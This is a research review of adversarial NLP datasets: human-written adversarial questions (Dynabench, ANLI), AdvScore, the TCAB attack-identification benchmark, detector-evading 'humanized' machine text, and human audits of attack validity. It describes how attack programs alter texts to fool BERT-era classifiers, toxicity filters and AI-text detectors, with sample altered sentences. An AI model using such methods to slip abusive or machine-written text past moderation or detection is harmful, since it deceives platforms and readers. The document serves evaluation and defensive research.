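If trying to fool a model makes people cover more of a task, the items they write should also be better to train on. Two controlled experiments built on Dynabench's software tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

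Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA or with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions per passage for a base payment of $0.75. Writers facing a model earned $0.15 more for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay. The team collected over 150,000 questions in seven months for about $50,000, including pilot studies.

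They then built training sets of equal size on matching passages. For the BERT comparison, one set contained about 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT, another contained a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, and the last contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave the exact answer after training on each set. SQuAD and BioASQ are ordinary question sets on Wikipedia and biomedical texts. DROP has many questions about numbers, and its makers also used a live model.

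| Training questions | Bartolo's questions against RoBERTa | SQuAD | BioASQ | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 60.0% | 35.6% | 34.1% |
| Random draw from the same writers | 21.3% | 65.4% | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 66.4% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. Kaushik and colleagues trained both RoBERTa and BERT. The BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than those trained on adversarial questions on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

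Questions that had fooled BERT were generally worse training data than a random sample of the same writers' questions, possibly in part because more of their answers were wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded all the work of any writer who failed too many of those checks. If the questions that seemed to fool BERT had anything like the share of doubtful labels found in ANLI, they would include more wrong answers than the random sample. The team didn't test this explanation.

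In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran the process for much longer on much less text. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for ten passages from old books over 20 rounds, with 550 hypotheses per round. One group wrote with no model, another wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third wrote against a model that the team retrained after every round. Other workers labelled every hypothesis, and the team kept it only if three out of three or four out of five people agreed. This removed 30% of the hypotheses written with no model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the retrained one (computed).

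For the test set, researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages without a model present, then removed 21 that too many crowdworkers had got wrong. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then lost its advantage. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, despite having about 10% fewer examples. The model trained on data written against the fixed model had an error rate between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

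The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models, which resembles the early rounds in which Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better. They collected five questions per passage from each writer, whereas Wallace and colleagues collected 1,100 hypotheses per passage in each group. With that many per passage, writers with no model to beat probably start repeating themselves. Data written against a fixed model also beat ordinary data in the end, so retraining the model can't be the whole explanation.

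The tests differed as well. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a model could handle new passages and new styles of question, while Wallace and colleagues tested whether it had mastered ten passages it had trained on. Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore beat ordinary writing for a fixed set of passages, but it is still unknown whether the advantage carries over to other texts.

### Is such a test fair to the model it was built against?

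Data that is useful for training can still make an unfair test. Bowman and Dahl object that a model can top an adversarial benchmark just by making different mistakes from the models used to choose the items. This objection applies to items written by people as much as to those generated by attack programs.

A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Let E(A) be the items in some large pool that model A gets wrong, and E(B) those that another model B gets wrong. If the builders keep only E(A) for the test, then

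B's score = 1 − |E(A) ∩ E(B)| ÷ |E(A)|

When a test contains only the items that model A got wrong, model B loses points only for the mistakes it shares with A. Suppose the full pool has 1,000 items and A gets 100 wrong. B gets 80 wrong, 60 of them shared with A, so it scores 40% on the test. Model C gets 150 wrong but shares only 30 with A, so it scores 70%. C scores 30 points higher than B despite making nearly twice as many mistakes in the full pool. Bowman and Dahl warned that developers could exploit this, for instance by pretraining a new model only on data that A had never seen, so that its mistakes would overlap less with A's.

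ANLI's results show a bias against the models its writers tried to fool. The BERT model used in round 1 scores 0% on that round's test set by design. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa led by about four points on MNLI. But RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the rounds written against RoBERTa, scoring 25.4% to BERT's 28.9% on round 2 and 22.1% to 28.8% on round 3. Phang and colleagues tested a wider range of models on the same rounds. Most scored at chance, RoBERTa scored well below it, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. They considered two datasets too few for firm conclusions, especially since writers had tried to fool only two of the models tested.

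People also avoid whatever the live model does well. In samples of 1,130 questions each from Kaushik and colleagues, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written against BERT and 50 of those that fooled it. BERT was probably good at dates, so a test made from the questions that fooled it would largely fail to show that another model was bad at dates.

In an appendix to *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues reply that items which fool several models expose weaknesses the models share. Their filter keeps only items that all three surrogate models get wrong, so one model's quirks should matter less. The reasoning is sound, and ELECTRA's results on Bartolo's questions fit it. Wang and colleagues' own evidence, ELECTRA's low score on Adversarial GLUE, is weaker, because that score may have a technical cause and the other three base models unrelated to the surrogates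 all beat RoBERTa.

All these models are also Transformers (the standard type of neural network for language) pretrained on large amounts of text, so a weakness they share may be peculiar to that type of model. Another drawback of requiring several models to fail is that mislabelled items pass this filter more easily than any others.

Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer use of adversarial writing, in which people try to fool each of several models and researchers compare how hard it is to find valid items that do so. This avoids testing a model only on items built from another model's mistakes. ANLI's confirmed error rates are a rough version of this comparison, though the passages and the number of tries allowed changed between rounds.

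### AdvScore

Another way to judge an adversarial test is to see whether people still beat models on it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure of this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

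p = σ(γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ))

where βᵢ is the test-taker's skill, θⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. The remaining term, γⱼ, describes how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. It is near zero for a question like "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer depends on whether one thinks of the country or the US state.

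Sung and colleagues combine three quantities for each question:

- *Margin (μ)* is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means the average among people, or among models, who are above the mean of their own group.
- *Disagreement (δ)* is how much the predicted probabilities vary among the most skilled people. It is meant to catch ambiguous questions.
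- *Discriminability (D)* is computed from γ and lies between 0 and 1. Working through their integral for a positive γ gives D = 1 − e^(−γ).

AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + D)

For example, suppose skilled people have skill 1, skilled models have skill 0, and a question has difficulty 0.5 and γ = 2. People then have a 73% chance of answering correctly and models 27%, so the margin is 0.46. With a disagreement of 0.1, the question's AdvScore is 0.78. A set's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a positive value means skilled people still do better than skilled models.

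The team applied the measure to four sets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe contains quiz questions that people wrote to beat a model, FM2 contains claims to check against evidence, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. The team created the fourth set, AdvQA, for the study from 399 questions that five trivia experts wrote while watching several models respond. After editing and objections from players, 182 remained. The abstract gives a total of 9,347 human responses, but the text gives 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

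| Set | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, so they are no longer adversarial. TrickMe had the highest score of the four sets in 2020, and its score then fell sharply but was still positive in 2024. AdvQA's score declined the least, but its lead deserves some caution because the same team designed the measure, built the set and awarded prizes to the writers whose questions scored highest.

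AdvScore can help find bad items, because if a question's recorded answer is wrong, skilled people will seem to fail it and its margin will shrink. But the formula is less informative about single questions than it appears. The two skill levels are fixed for a whole set, so as long as γ is positive, the margin has the same sign for every question in it. Every AdvQA question did score above zero. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. People got it right 45% of the time and models 17%, yet its AdvScore is −0.37. Sung and colleagues take such cases as evidence that raw success rates mislead. The raw rates do include weak models that the margin leaves out, but the negative sign comes from the set as a whole.

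The disagreement term has a similar problem. When γ is close to zero, the predicted probability is about 50% for everyone, so the predictions hardly vary and an ambiguous question avoids the penalty. It still gets a low AdvScore because its margin and discriminability are also small. FM2, for example, has both the lowest discriminability and the lowest disagreement of the four sets. AdvScore is therefore better for checking whether a whole set has expired than for finding its faulty questions. That check requires fresh model results. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so even the two positive scores may no longer hold.

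## The Text Classification Attack Benchmark and the case for automation

Asthana and colleagues built the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB) without the human checks used for Adversarial GLUE and ANLI. It includes every altered text that changed a model's answer, even if the alteration also changed the text's meaning. They could skip the checks because TCAB is meant for *attack identification*, which means working out whether a program has altered a text and, if so, which program.

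Asthana and colleagues base the project on the assumption that many attackers will use whatever public tool is convenient rather than write their own. If so, a website's operators can learn something about who is behind a wave of abuse or misinformation by identifying the tool. The team presents this as a complement to making models more robust, which often takes a lot of computing or reduces accuracy.

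### How programs made 1.5 million attacks

The team used two open-source libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* lists ready-made "recipes" that a user can run with a single command. Each recipe combines a goal, a way of changing the text, constraints on the changes, and a search method for choosing among them. TextFooler, described earlier, is one of these recipes.

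The team built the collection as follows:

1. *Train the models to attack.* They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a third language model, XLNet, on each of six datasets, which made 18 classifiers. Three datasets concern sentiment (tweets about climate change, long IMDB film reviews and SST-2) and three concern abuse (Wikipedia discussion pages, tweets from a hate-speech collection called Hatebase, and reader comments from news sites).
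2. *Choose the texts.* They attacked only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. In the abuse datasets they attacked only toxic texts, because people rarely want a harmless comment to be flagged.
3. *Run the attacks.* Twelve programs each had at most 500 queries to the classifier per text.
4. *Keep the successes.* Every altered text that changed the classifier's answer went into the collection, along with the original text, its label and the name of the program.
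5. *Add unaltered texts and split.* They mixed in unaltered texts and put 60% of the total into a training set, 20% into a validation set and 20% into a test set.

The twelve programs represent eleven methods, because both libraries have a version of TextBugger. Two programs had full access to the classifier, five had some information about it, and five could only submit texts and read the output. Over a year, they produced 1,504,607 successful attacks, and the team added 909,987 unaltered texts.

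Many of these attacks are variants of the same text. For each news comment and classifier, nine or ten of the twelve programs succeeded on average (computed from the published success rates). If "the acting is amateirish" were in the training set and "the acting is aateurish" in the test set, a detector could recognise the sentence without learning anything about the attack. The team therefore put all versions of a source text, including the unaltered one, in the same set.

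The mix of attacks also depends on how often the team ran each program. Working back from the SST-2 success rates gives about 90,000 attempts each for eight of the programs but only about 6,000 each for the other four, including TextFooler. TextFooler had the highest success rate on SST-2, at 94%, but supplied only 5,500 of the roughly 456,000 attacks. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of attack is, or would be, in practice.

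### The argument for scale

Asthana and colleagues give three reasons for not using human checkers. Human checking is expensive and tends to produce small datasets. A fully automatic process is easy to extend, since anyone can add a new attack, classifier or dataset by running the published code again. Finally, a detector needs enough examples to learn from.

TCAB's twelve programs, three models and six datasets make 216 combinations. A test set the size of Adversarial GLUE's, spread evenly over them, would have about 23 examples of each, while TCAB averages nearly 7,000 (both figures computed). It would be hard to train a detector to recognize a particular program's attacks from 23 examples, especially if some had to be set aside for testing.

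Not every detector needs so much data, though. According to *RedHerring Attack* (2025), attack detectors often use information from the attacked classifier instead of training a new model on the text. For example, an attack may make the classifier's confidence unusually low. The case for millions of examples is stronger for identifying which program made an attack than for detecting the attack, because identification requires learning what distinguishes each program from ten others.

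### Labels known by construction

TCAB can do without human checking because its main tasks don't depend on what the text means. In *attack detection*, a model decides whether a program has altered the text. In *attack labelling*, it picks the program from a known list that includes "none". The team knows the answer to both questions because they ran the program. The three versions of the review discussed earlier show how this differs from the sentiment label:

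| Text | Altered? | By which program? | Recorded sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the acting is amateurish" | no | none | negative |
| "the acting is amateirish" | yes | Pruthi | negative |
| "the acting is enthusiastic" | yes | IGA | negative (wrong) |

The last row is an invalid example for testing sentiment models, but a correctly labelled one for testing attack detectors. It is also correctly labelled for the smaller tasks the team proposes, such as finding which words changed or which classifier the attacker targeted, because the records contain the answers however badly the attack damaged the sentence.

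These labels also have weaknesses. Different programs can make the same edit. In one Wikipedia comment, both TextFooler and a genetic search replaced "moron" with "cretin", so a detector can't identify which program was responsible from that word alone. And "unaltered" means only that none of the team's programs changed the text. As Le and colleagues showed, people disguise insults by hand, so some "unaltered" abusive comments may contain misspellings meant to get past a filter. A detector that flags one of these comments will be marked wrong, even though a moderator might find the warning useful.

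### How well the first detectors did

The team tested several detectors. The simplest was a BERT model trained on the texts alone. The best added three kinds of measurements: surface features such as punctuation and odd characters, how predictable the wording was to other language models, and the attacked classifier's internal response to the text. It used a set of decision trees to combine all of these into a prediction.

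This detector averaged 91.7% accuracy at detecting attacks and 66.7% at naming the program. Guessing would give 50% and about 8%, since the naming task has twelve options (eleven methods and "none"). BERT alone averaged 89.9% and 59.7% (computed), so the extra measurements helped mainly with naming. The table shows the best detector's results, averaged over the three attacked models.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Successful attacks | Detecting an attack | Naming the program |
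|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-change tweets | 17 | 563,000 | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 152,000 | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 19 | 456,000 | 92.4% | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 68 | 45,000 | 91.6% | 53.7% |
| Hatebase tweets | 14 | 37,000 | 92.1% | 63.3% |
| News comments | 51 | 287,000 | 89.7% | 63.5% |

The attack counts are sums of the published figures for each program. They add up to about 1.54 million, slightly more than the stated total. The detector did not clearly do better on datasets with more attacks. The news comments have nearly eight times as many attacks as the Hatebase tweets, yet the detector identified the attack program about equally well on both. This is only weak evidence, because the texts differ in other ways too. A better test would train the same detector on increasing shares of one dataset, but the team did not report doing this.

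An accuracy of 91.7% would also be less useful in practice than it sounds, because the figure gives attacked and unaltered texts equal weight, and attacks are probably rare on most websites. If 1% of texts are attacks and the detector is right 91.7% of the time on both kinds, then out of 10,000 texts it would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 820 ordinary texts. About nine out of ten warnings would be false. In the system that *RedHerring Attack* describes, a human moderator has to read every flagged text.

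### Texts that no attacker would send

Examples can be correctly labelled and still be unrealistic. An attack that removes the insult from a message is useless to someone who wants to insult a stranger. If many of the attacks are like this, a detector may be learning to recognise texts that no sensible attacker would send.

*TaeBench* (2024) studied attacks on models that detect toxic comments and found that most existing attack recipes produced invalid or ambiguous examples. It also required a successful attack to read naturally, because a language model can easily detect unnatural ones.

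Bad examples can push a detector's score in either direction. One TCAB review says that a film "winds up accomplishing neither in full" and leaves the viewer "dissatisfied". TextFooler replaced "winds" with a word about the weather, producing "the movie gusty up accomplishing neither in full". Such mistakes raise the score because they make an attack easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. BAE, a program that uses BERT to find replacement words, changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in the same review. Examples like this lower the score because the result reads like an ordinary sentence, with few signs of an attack for a detector to find.

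Asthana and colleagues describe their attacks as low-effort, and a lazy attacker may well send clumsy texts without reading them. Researchers still use the same tools. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests a phishing filter with three of the recipes used for TCAB (DeepWordBug, Pruthi and TextBugger). But this only shows what researchers find convenient. We would need examples from real abuse or fraud to show that attackers use these tools too.

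The team concedes part of the objection, writing that many of the attacks change the text's true label and are "arguably not entirely successful". They add that a version with only human-verified attacks would help in studying successful attacks but would be much more expensive to create. They could have more cheaply reported the detector's accuracy separately on valid and invalid attacks in the sample that people had already checked.

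### Where automation stops

The argument for scale fails when the collection is used to measure robustness, because the attack programs only copy the original text's sentiment or toxicity label. The team's audit found that in about a third of the sampled attacks, the altered text no longer matched its label. This matters for attack detection only if it makes the texts unrealistic, but it makes robustness scores unreliable because models are graded against incorrect labels.

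*TaeBench* used its collection of comments to attack current moderation models and services, with success rates of up to 77%. That figure is meaningful only if the comments are still toxic, which cannot be determined from knowing which program produced them. *TaeBench* therefore made continued toxicity part of its definition of a successful attack.

### Detecting machine-written text

Newer collections apply the same approach to detecting whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Here an attack is any change that makes a machine-written text pass as human. The label again depends on the text's origin, so it stays correct even if an attack changes the meaning.

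*Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of this kind called Humanize-16K. It covers student essays, introductions to scientific papers, creative writing and news. For each of these four types, the team took 2,000 human-written texts and gave the titles or prompts of half of them to six language models, which wrote 1,000 new texts in total. They then made a "humanized" version of each machine-written text, bringing the collection to 16,000 texts. They also trimmed the texts so that detectors couldn't tell the groups apart by length.

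People edited only 250 of the 4,000 humanized texts. Three commercial tools sold for evading detectors produced 765, and language models prompted to vary the style or imitate a human sample produced the remaining 2,985 (computed). The human editors changed more than half of each text, and another person checked 10% of their work for meaning and fluency. Nobody needed to check who had written the texts, but reviewers read 100 from each of the four areas as a final check on quality. The reported pass rate is 99.5% in one place and 100% in another.

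Human editing cost about $2,000 of the roughly $2,500 that the team spent, but the commercial tools fooled the detectors more. Fast-Detect, which looks for unusually predictable wording, still recognised most of the human-edited texts but often failed on the commercial tools' output. Across all the humanized texts, its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher "machine" score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bao and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.850 by having a language model rewrite each text twice, once keeping its ideas and once keeping its style, and scoring the original and both rewrites. This method needed only 20 pairs of labelled texts to set its parameters, another sign that good detection doesn't always need a huge training set.

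Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further towards full automation with *MGTEVAL*, a platform on which users build their own test sets. A user uploads human-written texts, chooses a language model to write counterparts, and applies any of twelve attacks. The software labels the uploaded texts "human" and the generated ones "machine". Li and colleagues report no human check of the attacked texts.

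| Collection | Who or what altered the texts | What people checked | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAB | Twelve attack programs | Whether a sample kept its original label | Which program altered the text, if any |
| Humanize-16K | Human editors, commercial tools and prompted language models | Meaning and fluency of some edited texts; general quality of 400 texts | Whether a person or a machine wrote the original |
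| MGTEVAL | Up to twelve attacks chosen by the user | Nothing reported | Whether a person or a machine wrote the original |

Li and colleagues demonstrated the platform by comparing 26 detectors on 2,000 texts, half of them human-written. The published scores are for unattacked texts only, so they don't measure how well any detector resists the twelve attacks. The test set was also small, with only 200 texts, about 100 of them human-written. The team reports how many machine-written texts each detector catches when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of human ones, but with about 100 human texts, a single false alarm is a rate of about 1%. Automation makes it easy to generate more machine-written text, but measuring rare false alarms takes many texts known to be human.

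Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Modeling the Attack*, with 14,131 machine-written news texts but only 1,087 human ones. They altered machine-written texts in many ways, including swapping words for their antonyms, which changes the meaning but leaves the label "machine" correct. A detector trained on such texts gave limited protection. When allowed to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught 48.8% of texts altered by a mix of paraphrasing and other sentence-level changes. A second detector, which also measured how much a text changed when software cleaned it up, caught 82.6%. Both figures are uncertain because the test split drew on only about 109 human texts (computed), so the 1% limit depends on roughly one of them.

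Knowing a text's source also doesn't settle what "machine-written" should mean after heavy editing. Humanize-16K keeps that label on a text even after a person has rewritten more than half of it, a convention some readers would reject. A more practical problem is that Humanize-16K and MGTEVAL alter only the machine-written texts, as Teja and colleagues did in their training data. A detector can then do well by treating any sign of alteration as evidence of a machine. These tests would not show how often it flags an essay that a student wrote unaided and then ran through a paraphrasing tool.

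## What human checks of machine-made attacks have found

Whether an automatically generated test set can measure robustness depends on how many of its attacks keep the original text's correct answer. Several teams have asked people to judge this, and their estimates differ widely. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, raters found that 7% of TextFooler's successful attacks had changed a review's sentiment. Wang and colleagues estimated that around 90% of attacks were invalid or ambiguous. Much of the gap comes from differences in which attacks people read and what counted as a failure.

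### Where the 90% comes from

*Adversarial GLUE* reports in its abstract that attack programs tend to produce invalid or ambiguous examples, with about 90% of their output "either changing the original semantic meanings or misleading human annotators". The introduction adds that four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. People judged only the examples that had passed the transfer and fidelity filters, though both statements read as if they had judged every example.

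An appendix gives the losses at each step, which the table shows as percentages of all successful attacks, averaged over the five word-level programs. The last three columns are computed, the final one by applying the four-of-five rule to the same workers' error rates on unaltered items.

| Task | Failed to transfer | Failed the fidelity filter | Readers split | Readers agreed on another label | Kept | Rejected, of those people read | Unaltered items expected to fail |
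|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53% | 9% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71% | 25% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58% | 15% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70% | 15% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 68% | 14% |

Of every 1,000 successful attacks on SST-2, automatic filters discarded about 775 before anyone read them. People read the other 225 and rejected 120, or 53%. Together, the filters and the human readers removed about 90% of the attacks.

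An attack that fails to transfer to another model can still be valid. For example, a misspelling that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be clear to a reader. The whole process removed 90.0% of the successful SST-2 attacks from TextBugger, which makes such misspellings, and 90.6% of those from TextFooler. But readers rejected only 22% of the TextBugger candidates they saw, compared with 63% of TextFooler's (both computed). TextBugger had the lowest rejection rate of the word-level programs on all five tasks.

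The rejected candidates failed in two ways. On 18% to 31% of the candidates, depending on the task, at least four readers agreed on a label other than the recorded one (computed), so the attack had clearly changed the correct answer. On another 32% to 52%, the readers disagreed with one another, which shows that the text was unclear, though a majority may still have chosen the recorded label.

Even so, the alterations led readers to reject candidates far more often than the final column of the table would suggest for ordinary items. Agreement among readers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.74 on unaltered items but only between 0.11 and 0.38 on the altered candidates before the human filter.

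Nobody knows how many of the automatically discarded attacks were valid. Those that failed to transfer were probably valid more often than the ones people read, because mislabelled texts pass the transfer filter easily. A competent model's answer will differ from the wrong label, and this counts as a successful attack. Those that failed the fidelity filter had more words changed, so they were probably valid less often. The true share of invalid attacks could be above or below the 53% to 71% that readers found. Wang and colleagues cite the SememePSO paper, which found that validity could be as low as 65.5%. That would leave about a third of the labels wrong, a smaller share than the readers found.

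### The audit of the Text Classification Attack Benchmark

Asthana and colleagues applied no transfer or fidelity filter, so their audit is closer to a random sample of what attack programs produce. They drew 30 successful attacks for each combination of program, attacked model and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each altered text from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity. Toxic comments and positive reviews kept their label if the median rating was above 3, and negative reviews if it was below 3. The ratings covered 5,581 attacks and cost roughly $3,200.

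Overall, 67.6% of the attacks kept their label. The share was 81% for each of the three abuse datasets, but 48% to 52% for the three sentiment datasets. It varied little between the models the program had attacked.

The results for BAE on SST-2 were the worst, with 31% of labels intact. BAE takes its replacement words from BERT, and they often fit the sentence but reverse its sentiment. It changed a plum full of "rotten pulp" to one full of "fresh pulp", and a film that "never manages" to bring its ideas together to one that "still manages" to. Both reviews were originally negative, and the model's switch to a positive label was reasonable.

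Attacks are less likely to change the correct label of an abusive comment than that of a one-sentence film review, which may depend on a single adjective. A comment with several insults stays toxic if any of them survives. In one Wikipedia comment, TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", but the next sentence still calls the recipients fools with small brains or none.

The 67.6% figure describes the audit sample, which gives every combination about the same weight. The full collection leans heavily towards sentiment, since climate tweets and SST-2 supply about two-thirds of the attacks. Weighting the audit results by the actual number of attacks lowers the share of intact labels to 57% when weighted by dataset alone, or 60% when weighted by program as well (computed).

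The audit has a serious gap, because the team reports no ratings of unaltered texts. Without them, we can't tell how many labels the attacks changed and how many the workers would have disputed anyway. Several results suggest that the second group is large:

- DeepWordBug only alters characters, which can make a word hard to read but rarely reverses a review. Yet 42% of its SST-2 attacks counted as having lost their label.
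- On the climate tweets, all twelve programs scored between 44% and 58%, whatever they did to the text. Workers may often have disagreed with the original labels of those tweets.
- VIPER, which replaces characters with look-alikes, kept only 35% of labels on IMDB. If workers had picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, about 32% of the labels would have counted as intact (computed).

The scoring rule also treats a median rating of exactly 3 as a lost label on the two-label datasets. If a reader can't understand a garbled review and picks the middle of the scale, that rating therefore counts against the attack, even if the review's sentiment hasn't reversed.

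### Comparing the two papers on film reviews

Human checkers rejected similar shares of the attacks on film reviews in both projects, with 53% of the SST-2 candidates they read rejected for Adversarial GLUE and 49% in the audit by Asthana and colleagues. The overall rejection rates, about 90% for Adversarial GLUE and about 32% for the audit, differ mainly because the 90% includes everything the automatic filters removed, while the 32% is an average that includes abusive comments.

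The close match on SST-2 is partly a coincidence. Adversarial GLUE required four votes out of five, whereas a median rating needs only three workers on the right side of the scale. Under a three-vote rule, the Adversarial GLUE readers would have kept between 47% and 82% of the SST-2 candidates, depending on how the three-to-two votes went (computed). Those candidates had also passed a limit on the number of changed words and a transfer test. The limit should have raised the share kept, and the transfer test should have lowered it, because mislabelled texts pass such a test easily.

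The task also affects the rejection rate. Inference and question-matching items often depend on one detail, such as a number or a noun, so a small edit can change the answer. This probably explains part of the higher rejection rates on MNLI, QNLI and QQP, which have no counterparts in the other collection.

### Audits that included unaltered texts

Attack designers have usually tested their programs on very few people. Of the 15 attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, three had no human evaluation, and most of the others used fewer than ten participants; TextFooler's designers used two.

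Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people through LinkedIn, university networks and the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They ran nine word-level attack programs against DistilBERT, a version of BERT, on film reviews and Yelp reviews. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order and labelled each one positive or negative.

Participants gave the recorded label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The raw failure rate of 28.1% therefore overstates the damage, because participants also disagreed with 11.2% of the labels on untouched reviews. A correction depends on what the bad attacks did. Suppose they fully reversed a share s of the reviews, and participants made mistakes at the same rate as before. Then

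0.888(1 − s) + 0.112s = 0.719

which gives s ≈ 0.22. If the bad attacks instead turned reviews into toss-ups, 0.5 replaces 0.112 and s rises to about 0.44. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the attacks, roughly, did some harm to the label.

Results varied widely between programs. Labels on texts altered by IGA, TextFooler, a genetic search and an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues were almost as reliable as those on unaltered texts, with no statistically significant difference. BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to choose replacement words, scored 55.4%, barely better than guessing. IGA scored 87.5%, the best of the nine, so its change of "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" was not typical of its output.

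Participants marked 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, so they noticed tampering much more often than the label results might suggest. Many attacks therefore produce text that looks odd but keeps its original label.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* adds results for four programs on 170 IMDB reviews. Raters judged sentiment on a five-point scale, and each text received between three and four ratings on average. Their ratings of the unaltered reviews had a correlation of 0.89 with the original labels. The table compares the share of labels that stayed the same in each audit, for the programs that every audit tested.

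| Program | Asthana audit, SST-2 | Asthana audit, IMDB | 378-person survey, three review datasets | People-versus-programs study, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43% | 41% | 86% | 93% |
| Faster genetic search | 48% | 57% | 84% | 86% |
| SememePSO | 52% | 49% | 64% | 82% |
| BAE | 31% | 45% | 55% | 82% |

For TextFooler on IMDB, the results are 41% and 93%. Both teams used the same software library and the same source of reviews, so the attacks should have been similar. The 41% is based on about 45 attacks, so its margin of error is roughly 14 points (computed), far too small to explain the gap. Middle ratings explain some of the gap, since the people-versus-programs study left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3. But the most likely explanation is that many ratings in the audit by Asthana and colleagues were noisy. The results of the two audits that also tested unaltered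 texts are much closer to each other, and in both, TextFooler mostly preserved the labels.

Long reviews are also more likely to keep their labels when a few words change. In one IMDB review, TextFooler changed "the dullest movies" to "the neatest movies", which fooled the model. Raters still gave the full review 1.0 out of 5, the most negative score possible, because the rest of the text was clearly negative.

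### Why successful attacks are worse than failed ones

The people-versus-programs study also shows how selecting for success raises the share of bad examples. Forty-three crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by swapping single words, and were told to preserve the meaning. They saw how each swap affected the model's confidence, and changed its answer on 48.8% of the reviews. Only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the four programs.

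Of the workers' edits that failed to fool the model, 90% kept the review's sentiment. The programs showed the same pattern more weakly, with 97% to 100% of failed attacks keeping the sentiment in the three programs that had any failures. The model classified 93.8% of ordinary reviews correctly, so changing a review's actual sentiment was one dependable way to change the model's answer. Workers who ran out of substitutions that kept the sentiment may have drifted towards doing this.

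This selection effect should grow as models improve. Suppose 5 of every 100 edits reverse a review's sentiment and the model correctly changes its label each time, so that all 5 are wrongly counted as successful attacks. If the model also mislabels 20 of the reviews whose sentiment the edits preserved, then 5 of the 25 successes, or 20%, are invalid. If a better model mislabels only 5 of those reviews, half of the successes are invalid, although the edits are no worse. A validity rate measured on BERT-era classifiers therefore can't be assumed to hold for attacks on stronger models.

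### When readers judge meaning instead of the label

Morris and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 100 successful attacks for each combination of program and dataset. They showed ten workers the original and altered texts side by side and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The team considered meaning preserved if the average rating was at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

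Morris and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk's ready-made form, which asks how similar two sentences are, makes word-substitution attacks look better than they are, because people tend to call sentences similar when most of the words match. Even with a clearer question, only about five of the ten workers, on average, chose the most common answer.

The team then tightened TextFooler's limits until workers, on average, agreed that the attacks preserved meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word pairs and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. On five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Most of this drop came from the word-similarity limit, since success rates rose to between 53% and 87% without it.

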